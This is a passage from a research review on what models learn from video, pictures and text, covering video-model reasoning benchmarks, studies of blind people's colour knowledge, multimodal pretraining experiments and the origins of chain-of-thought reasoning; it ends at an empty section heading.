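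Sparse models reduce the imbalance. Tong and colleagues tested a kind called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. When the models had 16 times as many experts as they used at once, b was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the relative need for visual data would rise about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at a trillion. The imbalance shrinks mainly because sparse models need more language data, while their need for visual data hardly changes. The model also assigned more experts to text than to images, although its training encouraged it to use them all equally.

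### What raw video adds to a model that reads

Training on unlabelled video did not worsen the models' predictions of ordinary web pages. But on a private collection of notes that differed more from the training text, Tong and colleagues found that the predictions were slightly worse than those of a model trained on text alone. Captioned pictures harmed predictions more than video did, which the researchers attribute to the differences between captions and web text.

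Training the model on 520 billion tokens of video did almost nothing to help it with text. This counts somewhat against the idea that video contains general knowledge that any model could use. But the network had separate layers for text and vision between its shared ones, which may have limited transfer between the two. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion parameters active at a time, and they received only one frame per second, so a kettle lid that rattles several times a second may appear still.

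Transfer in the opposite direction was easier to find. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the images the models generated. Tong and colleagues note that this is partly because the tests describe the required image in words, which gives an advantage to a model that processes text better.

Raw video did help with other visual tasks. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other data, such as unlabelled video, answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. In another test, models had to predict a moving robot's next view from four frames and a written description of a movement. Replacing half of their 100 billion tokens of robot footage with general video made the predictions more useful for planning a route. In a run of 200 billion tokens, robot footage needed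 to make up only about 1% of the data. The models evidently learned something general from video about how scenes change as a viewer moves.

### Noise, repetition and the training objective

The simplest explanation for the gap is that pixels contain too much noise and repetition. Finzi and colleagues found that nearly all the information in the small pictures they measured was unpredictable. A good set of codes can discard much of this information. Tong and colleagues compared successive layers of SigLIP 2, the network that supplied their codes. A simple classifier identified 12.8% of a standard set of photographs using the first layer and 86.3% using the last. Over the same layers, pictures reconstructed from the codes lost detail, and their average squared error rose about sevenfold.

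But the models of Bai and Rajasegaran also used codes instead of pixels, and they still lacked general abilities. When Tong and colleagues gave their models raw pixels, the models drew worse pictures but were only slightly worse at answering questions. Noise seems to make visual learning less efficient without determining what a model can learn. SigLIP 2 is also weak evidence that pixels are the problem, because its own training relied on language.

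Another possibility is that developers train video models on the wrong objective. LeCun, for example, proposes predicting features instead of pixels. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2026) kept pixels and diffusion but changed the training. Its models solved mazes, sliding puzzles and block-stacking tasks by generating a video of the solution.

Video models usually generate every frame of a fixed-length clip together. Zhang and colleagues had theirs generate one short segment at a time, with each segment depending on the earlier ones, and produce a special frame when the puzzle was finished. They also trained the models on noisier pictures. If a training picture contains only a little noise, the next move is already visible and the model just has to sharpen it. With more noise, the model has to work out the move. They changed the usual noise level t′ to

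t = s·t′ / (1 + (s − 1)t′)

where 0 is a clean picture, 1 is pure noise and s is greater than 1. If s were 5, a noise level of 0.5 would become 0.83. A last stage of training concentrated on mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model generated new continuations from just before the error and then trained on one that succeeded.

Together these changes raised the average success rate from 23.3% to 83.8%, with every move required to be legal. They also improved a small network that started from random parameters and was trained only on the games, so the gains didn't depend on anything learned from captions. This is strong evidence that the usual way of training misses much of what a model could learn from video. But the training videos, up to 10,000 for each game, showed correct solutions to the same kinds of puzzle, and ordinary footage contains very few of these.

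### Films without questions

Web text includes many questions followed by answers. For example, a traveller in La Paz asks why the lentils are still hard, and someone explains that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. A language model is trained on millions of exchanges like this, so it practises identifying what someone wants and what would count as a solution, even though nobody built those tasks into the training. A video model gets no comparable practice from predicting the next frame of a boiling kettle, because the film contains no question or answer.

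A way to test this explanation is to add tasks to the footage. The developers of a collection called VBVR did so with a million synthetic films of puzzles and their solutions, which they used to give existing video models further training. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, then tested the results on 27 kinds of visual task with realistic pictures. The average score of one model, Wan2.2, rose from 21.5 to 41.2 out of 100. The improvement depended heavily on how much the test resembled the training:

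| Overlap between test tasks and training puzzles | Wan2.2 before | Wan2.2 after | Wan2.1 before | Wan2.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 15.3 | 55.8 | 11.3 | 25.1 |
| Partly similar | 17.8 | 34.9 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| No overlap | 29.2 | 35.4 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

So films with clear tasks teach what ordinary films don't, but the benefit is small or absent for unfamiliar tasks. This fits the view that web text works well because people have asked and answered an enormous variety of questions in it. It doesn't prove that the tasks have to be in words, because the puzzle films may have been too similar, and a more varied collection might transfer better.

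Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that their models needed captioned pictures to become good at answering questions about images or drawing what someone described, and that unlabelled video was no substitute. This is partly unsurprising, because both skills involve words.

### Smaller budgets and tests in words

Video models may also be weaker because developers have used less computation to train them. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest of Rajasegaran and colleagues' models took roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations to train, about a fiftieth of what GPT-3 took in 2020. The main efficiency comparisons in Tong and colleagues went up to 10²¹ operations. Text models trained with so little computation aren't impressive either. The companies behind the best commercial video generators don't publish how much computation they use, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining gap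 it explains, or whether the generators' apparent progress comes from more computation, better data or a different design.

Finally, the usual tests of general ability favour language, since both the questions and the answers are in words. A model that understood physical objects such as kettles but couldn't read would fail all of them. Visual tests can produce a different ranking. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave mazes to Google's video generator, Veo 3, and its language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the mazes were drawn in typed characters, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on 9 × 9 ones. It generally struggled when the maze was a picture.

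### Abilities that nobody trained Veo 3 for

The same study is the best-known evidence that video models are starting to become general. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second film with the picture as its first frame. The 62 informal tasks included outlining objects, removing blur, rolling a burrito and showing which things would fit into a backpack. They made twelve films for each task and judged how many succeeded. They also measured seven tasks more carefully. They say that Veo 3 wasn't trained for any of these uses.

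Given ten attempts at each 5 × 5 maze, Veo 3 found a legal path at least once in 78% of mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Google announced the two models about five months apart and released them about three months apart. On a task that required lining up all the animals in a picture without losing any, Veo 3 reached 93% with ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. Veo 3 outlined separate objects about as accurately as Google's image editor Nano Banana, but less accurately than specialised programs.

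Counting a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is a lenient standard. If every maze were equally hard, a model that solved each one 14% of the time would reach 78% with ten attempts. Even a 14% success rate suggests real ability, since a random path would nearly always hit a wall, but someone who needs the answer still has to know which of the ten videos is correct. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones.

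Veo 3 separated objects more accurately when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, scoring 0.74 rather than 0.66. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because film-makers often use green screens. Green-screen footage is hardly raw data, since people arrange the scene to make objects easy to separate.

### Smooth films of wrong answers

Harder tests have given less encouraging results. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six video models on 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video from 0 to 4 on five qualities. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45. The best score for visual stability was 2.43, but no model scored above 0.59 for following the instructions. In one example, Veo 3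 was supposed to move a cucumber but generated a new one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

With so few problems, small differences between the models mean little. The low scores for instructions also make the result hard to interpret, because a model may fail a geometry problem by misreading the request. The test therefore measures both how well a video model connects words to pictures and how well it reasons with pictures.

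The larger test from He and colleagues has 810 problems. They judge the whole film, so a toy car that reaches the end of a maze by driving through a wall loses points. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0, and Veo 3.1, a successor to Veo 3, scored 32.0. Each score multiplies progress towards the goal by a measure of how well the film obeyed the rules, with partial credit for both, so it isn't a success rate. He and colleagues also kept a kind of task only if, in a trial, at least one leading model solved it and at least one failed. A middling score therefore partly reflects the design, and it can't be compared directly with scores on tests of language models.

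The most informative experiment gave the models the solution by describing in the prompt, as explicitly as possible, what should happen. Some models improved, but only to a limited extent. If a model still fails when given the solution, reasoning can't be the only problem. Many of the films broke the laws of physics as well as the rules. In one, a laptop's lid tilts upwards and the cup standing on it doesn't roll off.

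### Frames and denoising steps

Wiedemer and colleagues compared these films to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. In their "chain of frames", each frame is a step towards the solution. If the comparison is right, video models might improve by generating longer films, as language models have improved by writing out longer reasoning.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that most of a video diffusion model's reasoning happens across the steps in which it removes noise from all the frames together. At each step, they calculated the finished video that the model was on course to produce. In a maze, several faint paths appeared at first, and all but one gradually faded. They found competing solutions of this kind in 72% of the 200 examples they checked.

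They also replaced every frame with noise at a single step, which reduced the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage, because the model could restore the frame from its neighbours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since noise in every frame destroys more information than noise in one. The faint early paths are more convincing evidence that the model works on the whole route at once.

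Wang and colleagues report that models can correct their own mistakes during this process. He and colleagues looked for such corrections in four open models and found almost none. Between any two of the steps they examined, fewer than 1% of the films changed from a wrong solution to a right one, while up to 24.8% changed from one wrong solution to another. The studies used different models, and most of Wang and colleagues' examples come from a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on puzzles, which may explain part of the disagreement. But a model that corrects itself less than 1% of the time can still produce a few examples of correction, so the count is better evidence of what usually happens.

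If the solution forms during the denoising steps, generating a longer video won't necessarily give the model more steps to work it out. A video model typically takes the same number of steps for an easy maze as for a hard one, whereas a language model can write more before answering a harder question. Zhang and colleagues' segment-by-segment method partly removes this limit, because a longer puzzle gets more segments, each with its own denoising steps.

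### Captions and rewritten prompts

Even a perfect score from Veo 3 wouldn't show that pixels alone can produce general abilities. Veo 3 can follow written instructions only because its training connected videos with words. According to Google's technical report, several versions of Gemini wrote captions for the training data, at different levels of detail. These captions name objects and actions and leave out irrelevant parts of a scene. Gemini learned to do this largely from human writing, so some of the human processing in web text reaches Veo 3 through the captions.

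A language model may also help when someone uses Veo, because Google's service for developers has one rewrite each request before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this model probably solved some of the problems itself, such as a Sudoku. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures for the mazes, the symmetrical patterns and a robot navigation task, and it couldn't reliably solve them alone. This makes it unlikely that the rewritten prompts for those tasks contained the answers. But the rewriter could still have helped by stating the rules more clearly, and they didn't report this check for most of the 62 informal tasks.

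Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, showed that this kind of help can improve generated videos. They first tested video generators on 38 kinds of task and found that the videos looked good but often broke the rules. They then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to look at the first frame, work out the rules and the goal, and write a short, explicit prompt. They trained it only on judgements of its text, never on finished videos. The rewritten prompts substantially improved the results of several video generators without changing the generators.

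A developer could therefore announce better "video reasoning" after improving only the language model. Testing with the rewriter turned off would remove this problem, but not the influence of captions in training. Removing that influence would require training a large model on video alone and letting users specify tasks with pictures, as Bai and colleagues did. Their model is much less capable than Veo 3, but it is better evidence about learning without words.

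### Learning a rule by watching

Recent language-based agents, models that operate a computer or a robot, can learn from videos that people show them. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 tasks that each depend on an arbitrary rule, such as which cards to put in a box or how to format a notice. Agents received either a written description of the rule or a video of a person applying it, from which they had to infer the rule. Agents given neither succeeded at most 8% of the time.

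These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Agent | Computer tasks, text | Computer tasks, video | Robot tasks, text | Robot tasks, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 | 77.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

For the two strongest agents, it made almost no difference whether the rule came as text or video. GPT-6 Astra's apparent advantage with video amounts to two tasks out of 110 on computers and two out of 50 with the robot. The weaker agents mostly did better with text, as expected if text makes a rule easier to find. The strongest agents rarely failed the robot tasks because they couldn't find the rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks that used those rules.

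The videos were also far from raw data, because a person planned each demonstration to convey one rule, much as the writer of the kettle sentence kept only two quantities. An agent that can learn from such a video might still learn little from an hour of unplanned footage of somebody's kitchen.

The experiment compares text and video as input to models after pretraining has given them most of their abilities. An agent that watches someone sort cards can already recognise cards, guess what people usually intend and form a hypothesis about a rule. It may have learned all of this from text, so the experiment doesn't show that training on video would have taught it these abilities.

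## How much of the visible world can be learned from text

People have written a great deal about what things look like. If text is good training material because it contains the world as people have already processed it, a learner who has never seen anything should be able to learn much about the visible world from it. People born blind are the closest human case, because what they know about the colour of a banana comes from other people. Unlike a text-only learner, though, they can also touch and hear things and ask questions.

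### What people born blind know

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny had people born blind and sighted people sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and rank them by size and height. The groups largely agreed except on colour, though they sometimes differed in the details. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears as larger than cows.

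The result for colour is odd, because colour was the property sighted people found easiest to put into words. Someone who learned about animals by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey" should know colours best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can work out that they have fur and wings, but hardly anything else about a flamingo suggests that it is pink.

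Bedny's group returned to colour in 2021 and found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both judged two bananas, or two stop signs, more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had evidently learned from conversation why things have the colours they do more reliably than which colours those are. This supports the processed-text view for explanations, but people often don't mention the colours themselves because most people can see them.

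Blind people also know how colours relate to one another. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many can say that red is closer to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. But colour seems to matter less to how blind people organise objects. In an experiment described in *Haptic Compensation*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour to group them.

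The largest differences between blind and sighted people concern animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted participants did. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups disagreed more about how similar two birds or two mammals are than about how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Some of this may reflect what each group pays attention to. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare animals by appearance, while experts rely more on behaviour and ecology. Nobody knows whether blind and sighted ornithologists would disagree as much.

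### Colours, pitches and maps in language models

Raja Marjieh and colleagues published a similar test of language models in 2024. They asked GPT models how similar two colours, pitches, tastes or other sensations were, and compared the answers with people's. The models' answers correlated with human judgments in all six domains tested. The researchers could use the models' ratings to reconstruct the colour wheel, in which the hues form a circle, and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, showed no improvement specific to the visual task.

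The models learned less about sensation than these results suggest, because they received a written code for each stimulus. A web colour code such as #FF0000 gives amounts of red, green and blue, using a system that engineers designed around human colour vision. Similar colours therefore often have similar codes. A blind person who hears the word "crimson" can't tell from the word itself which colours it resembles.

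A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 ordinary words on properties such as how strongly each word relates to sight or to hand movements. The models matched people best on properties that don't depend on the senses, less well on sensory ones and worst on those involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual properties. Xie and Alanwar cite a related finding that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people make.

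Maps are easier to recover from text than colours. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and recorded the models' internal numbers, a. They then fitted a simple formula to part of the list:

estimated latitude and longitude = W·a + b

The fit determines the constants W and b. The formula located most of the places left out of the fit fairly well. The same method could estimate the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. If a model's numbers for La Paz and Lima contain the cities' positions in this form, the model has learned more than separate facts about each city.

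But a rough map doesn't require much understanding. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from newspapers, using little more than how often the cities appeared in similar contexts. This worked because writers tend to mention nearby places together. A model can also give good directions without an accurate map. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. It nearly always proposed a legal turn, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers added detours.

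### Text as preparation for seeing

Text might also prepare a model to learn from pictures later. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text alone, then connected them to a network that converts pictures into features. They trained the combined models fairly briefly on captions and questions, then tested them on 16 sets of visual questions. Models that had first trained on more text generally gave better answers.

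To find out which text helped, Han and colleagues trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, food or literature. The models that did best on questions about space, counting and depth had trained either on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text about visible things, such as art and food. A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping, while adding more reasoning text kept improving visual reasoning.

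Text seems to help a model with vision mainly by teaching it how to reason about what it sees. It also seems to teach what things look like, which a model can learn from a modest number of descriptions. Recognising what is in the picture depended more on the later visual training and on the network that supplied the features. That network had learned from captioned photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone taught the models to see.

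### Adding text to pictures and pictures to text

*Learning to See Before Seeing* put text first. Researchers at Meta and Oxford tested both directions by training models on text and pictures together from random parameters, in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), published in August. They held one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of another:

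| Held at 50 billion tokens | Added | Effect of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Web text | Every visual measure improved |
| Web text | Pictures for the model to describe | Language scores fell slightly |
| Web text | Pictures for the model to generate | No clear change in language |

Each increase in text improved the models' answers to visual questions, with the largest relative gains on questions that required knowledge or reading charts. The models also generated better pictures, even without a written description. The default set-up used SigLIP 2, which had learned from language, but the same pattern appeared with raw pixels.

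The improvement has several possible causes. Adding 200 billion tokens to 50 billion makes training five times as long. As in Tong and colleagues' study, tests that use words favour models that read better. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 12 sets of visual questions in which a large share of the answers survived even when the picture was severely or totally blurred. The models also learned to describe pictures from captions, so even a model trained on no web text had learned from some human descriptions.

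Another experiment in the same study is harder to reconcile with the idea that text helps because of its meaning. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of pictures and 50 billion tokens of either web pages, random strings of letters, or "words" each made of one repeated letter. The repeated letters reduced the error in generating pictures more than the web pages did. In a version with raw pixels and no written descriptions, the repeated letters reduced the error by 2.8% compared with training on pictures alone. Meaningless text can therefore help a model generate pictures, much as cellular automata helped models learn language.

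In the other direction, pictures of a single solid colour made the models better at predicting web text, while real photographs made them slightly worse. The researchers think that learning any second kind of data brings some benefit, but that a complicated kind also takes up capacity needed for the first. Photographs may therefore have failed to help partly because the models were small. None of this explains the gains on questions that require knowledge, since a model can't learn what a pie chart is from repeated letters.

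### What the pictures themselves contribute

Adding captioned pictures to a text corpus also adds the captions, so a change in language ability could come from the pictures or the captions. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong held the amount of text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying writing. General language ability stayed about the same, and the models improved at spatial reasoning in text. With the largest addition, the researchers estimated that a model needed about 10% less computation on the text to predict it equally well.

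The group's October study, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separated the pictures from the words. At each of six sizes, they trained two models on the same 325 billion tokens in the same order. One received the pictures. The other received the same number of blank tokens where the pictures should have been, but still read all the captions and surrounding text. Both had to predict only the text. Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of the pictures as

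gap = (loss with blanks − loss with pictures) / loss with pictures

On ordinary text, the gap stayed between −0.095% and 0.128% and averaged close to zero, so the earlier 10% saving probably came from the additional writing. On text that accompanied pictures, the gap grew from about 3% to 8% as computation increased. This is less surprising, because having the picture helps a model predict its caption.

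The models' average scores on 15 general language tests were also similar, but their spatial reasoning differed. On spatial problems given entirely in words, the largest model scored 44.25% when trained with pictures and 39.87% when trained with blanks. The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning how to rearrange blocks. For example, the model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of one set of block puzzles, while the model trained with blanks solved 21.0%.

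Vision could plausibly help with spatial reasoning, because a writer who describes a stack of blocks rarely explains how moving one block changes the whole arrangement. The advantage from vision was 3.62 points in a model with 128 million active parameters, but about 1.2 points in two much larger ones. Wu and colleagues note that the results don't establish what would happen if they repeated the training from different random starting points. Even without pictures, spatial accuracy rose from 15.10% in the smallest model to 39.87% in the largest, so increasing scale improved accuracy far more than adding vision did.

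Together, the August and October studies suggest that text helps with vision more than pictures help with text. The processed-text view predicts this, since text already contains much of what a picture could teach about the subjects people write about. Vision may still have much to teach. Few web pages depend on spatial reasoning, so an average over all web text can hide a gain in it. Pictures also made up less than a quarter of the October training tokens, and the models never had to predict them. Neither study tested what a large amount of video would add.

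### Learning to see without language

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used two billion web images to test whether networks need people's descriptions to learn good visual features. If they do, networks trained with captions should always have an advantage. One set of networks learned to match each image to its caption, a method called CLIP. The other set used only the images and learned to give similar features to different crops of the same picture. Earlier comparisons often didn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because the caption-trained networks had much larger and more varied image collections.

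Trained on the same images, the language-free networks kept improving up to 7 billion parameters, while CLIP largely stopped improving after 3 billion. From 5 billion parameters, the language-free networks could exceed CLIP's average score on 16 sets of visual questions. They nearly caught up even at reading text and charts, where captions had seemed most important. Language-free networks trained on ImageNet, a smaller and less varied collection, did not improve with size.

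This is strong evidence that a network can learn useful visual categories without words, but weaker evidence that vision alone is enough for general ability. To answer the questions, Fan and colleagues connected each network to Llama 3, a language model, and trained the combination on questions about pictures. The networks supplied the visual features, and Llama 3, which had already learned from text, used them to produce the answers. People had also influenced the image collection, since its developers selected pictures whose captions matched a list of concepts.

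Language can still make visual learning more efficient. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained image classifiers with an additional loss:

L = L_class + λ‖S_v − S_l‖² / N²

L_class penalises wrong labels. S_v is a table of how similar the classifier's features are for each pair of the N pictures in a batch, and S_l is the same table for a language model's representations of their class descriptions. λ sets the weight of the second term. If the language model's representations of kettles and saucepans are similar, the second term pushes the classifier's features for them to be similar too. This raised accuracy on one set of small photographs from 58.73% to 65.63%. On CIFAR-10, an easier set, the gain was 5.1 points with a fifth of the training pictures and 0.3 points with all of them.

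However, passing the pictures' features through a layer from a language model lowered accuracy on two of three standard tests. The benefit depended on how the researchers used the language model, and in the first method it came from relations between categories that people had already worked out. Together with Fan and colleagues' results, this suggests that language helps a visual learner, but helps less as the learner gets more images and parameters.

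### When the picture and the text disagree

Most current multimodal models combine visual features with a language model, so it matters which one they rely on. Xie and Alanwar gave six such models two conflicting pieces of evidence about the position of a marker on a ruler. A picture showed the marker as a blob, more or less blurred, and a sentence gave a range of positions. Suppose the picture indicates 0.60 and the sentence 0.50. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate weights the picture by

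w = (1/σ_p²) / (1/σ_p² + 1/σ_s²)

where σ_p and σ_s are the typical errors of the picture and the sentence. If the sentence is typically off by twice as much as the picture, w is 0.8 and the best estimate is 0.58. People combine sight and touch in roughly this way.

All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted less than they should have, by between 11% and 82% of the ideal amount. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model that seems to give the picture a weight of 0.3 may therefore be ignoring it on most attempts and reading it on the rest. Copying was correct when the sentence was exact, but on average the models gave the picture less weight than its reliability justified.

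In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar changed the colours of objects in photographs, for instance by making a banana purple, and asked the models what colour the objects were. The models gave the colour in the picture 64–79% of the time. They did so 4 to 9 percentage points less often when the question mentioned "the banana" instead of "the object". What the models had learned about bananas therefore affected their answers, but much less than an explicit statement about the marker did.

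Models favour text, perhaps partly because they usually learn it first. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers took models trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text and gave each the same further training on text and pictures. The more text a model had been trained on beforehand, the less it attended to the picture when describing it. But learning text first may do little practical harm. In a larger experiment that equalised the amount of visual data, introducing pictures from the start raised the average score on visual questions only from 40.66% to 41.42%.

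A model can also learn to ignore text. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, which controls a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction indicated what to do. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for another of these goals, the robot carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In another set, the arrangement of objects had always predicted the task during training. The robot almost never followed a replacement instruction in this set, and nearly always did the task it had seen with that arrangement in training. A second robot model, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of such cases and completed neither the new task nor the usual one in 42%.

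This suggests that a model ignores whichever source added nothing during training, but the results of a direct test were more complicated. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot model on the first set of tasks with a coloured square in every camera image. Each task had its own colour, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. When the square and the instruction later conflicted, the model still followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without the squares. Xie and Alanwar think the model never learned to use the square because its earlier training had already taught it to follow instructions.

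## Whether models learned to reason from written explanations

Language models often answer a difficult question better if they write out some steps first. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. The next year, Jason Wei and colleagues found that a large model would write out steps without further training if the prompt contained a few worked examples, and called these steps a chain of thought. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to each question. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems.

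The processed-text view suggests that models learned to reason from the many worked solutions, proofs and arguments on the web. To predict the answer straight after "(7 − 4) × 7 =", a model has to do two operations at once. If the page first gives 7 − 4 = 3 and then 3 × 7 = 21, each prediction takes only one. A model trained on many such pages gets practice at doing each step and at ordering the steps. But written-out steps could also help for a reason unrelated to training on worked solutions, and much of the reasoning in current models appeared only after reinforcement learning.

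### Linking facts that never appear together

Writing out steps helps a model even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit to how facts are spread across documents. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages describe the climate of "France's capital" in those words. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two facts it has seen often.

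The same thing happens with probabilities. Imagine a corpus in which some pages give a town's altitude and the temperature at which water boils there, and others give the boiling temperature and how long lentils take. No page gives both altitude and cooking time. Half the towns are high up, and:

- Water boils below 90 °C in 90% of the high towns and 10% of the low ones.
- Lentils take over an hour in 80% of the towns where water boils below 90 °C and in 20% of the others.

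If altitude affects lentils only through the boiling temperature, the chance of slow lentils in a high town is

P(slow | high) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that has to answer immediately tends to give the overall share of towns where lentils cook slowly, 50%, because its training text never mentioned altitude and cooking time together. A model that writes the boiling temperature first makes two predictions that it was trained to make. Nine times out of ten it writes "below 90 °C" and then puts the chance of slow lentils at 80%. Otherwise it puts the chance at 20%. Its answers average 74%, although any single attempt can mislead.

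Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce this kind of error for chains of any length when training pulls every learned probability towards an even guess. In the example, if training pulls each link a tenth of the way towards 50%, the two-step answer is 69%, which is about 5 points too low, compared with 24 points for an even guess.

They also trained small transformers on artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that influenced one another. Each training sample listed the values of a few neighbouring variables, in lines such as "X42=1". The researchers then asked about pairs that had never appeared together. Models that first generated values for other variables were much more accurate than models that answered directly, and they usually chose useful variables without help. These intermediate steps brought no substantial benefit when nearly all the variables appeared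 in every sample, and they didn't help when the variables in a sample had little influence on one another. Learning from small neighbourhoods and then reasoning also took less training. A model trained on all the variables together, including the tested pairs, needed over three times as much training to do as well without steps.

None of the training samples contained worked solutions or explanations. The models learned to reason in steps just because related facts appeared together. This supports the processed-text view only in a weaker form, in which writers help by deciding which facts to put together. Cameras also record neighbouring things together, and Prystawski and colleagues suggest that human reasoning may similarly come from what people see and hear around them. But a camera records a lot of unrelated detail that a writer would leave out.

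### Tracing answers back to documents

These artificial worlds show that a model can learn to reason without reading any reasoning, but they don't show that large language models learned this way. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that influenced real models' answers. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions to each of two Cohere models, which had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

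The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can do that for 5 million documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the change with

influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

- ∇L(x) is how the loss on document x changes with each parameter. Training on x moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
- H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained model, which determines how far the parameters would move.
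- ∇f is how the log-probability of the model's answer changes with each parameter.

A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely. The researchers then checked how often the 500 most influential documents for a question contained its answer:

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

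For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with the answer to one of the steps, but they ranked lower in influence. The most influential documents tended to show the same procedure with other numbers. A document showing how to calculate the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One such document was a short program that divided the difference in y by the difference in x. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as its share of the training data would predict.

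This is the most direct evidence that models learn to reason from texts in which people show how to do something. But it covers only easy mathematics, and the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data. The models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. Some of those documents may not count as explanations. The slope program, for example, contains a method but doesn't explain why it works.

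### Habits of checking and backtracking

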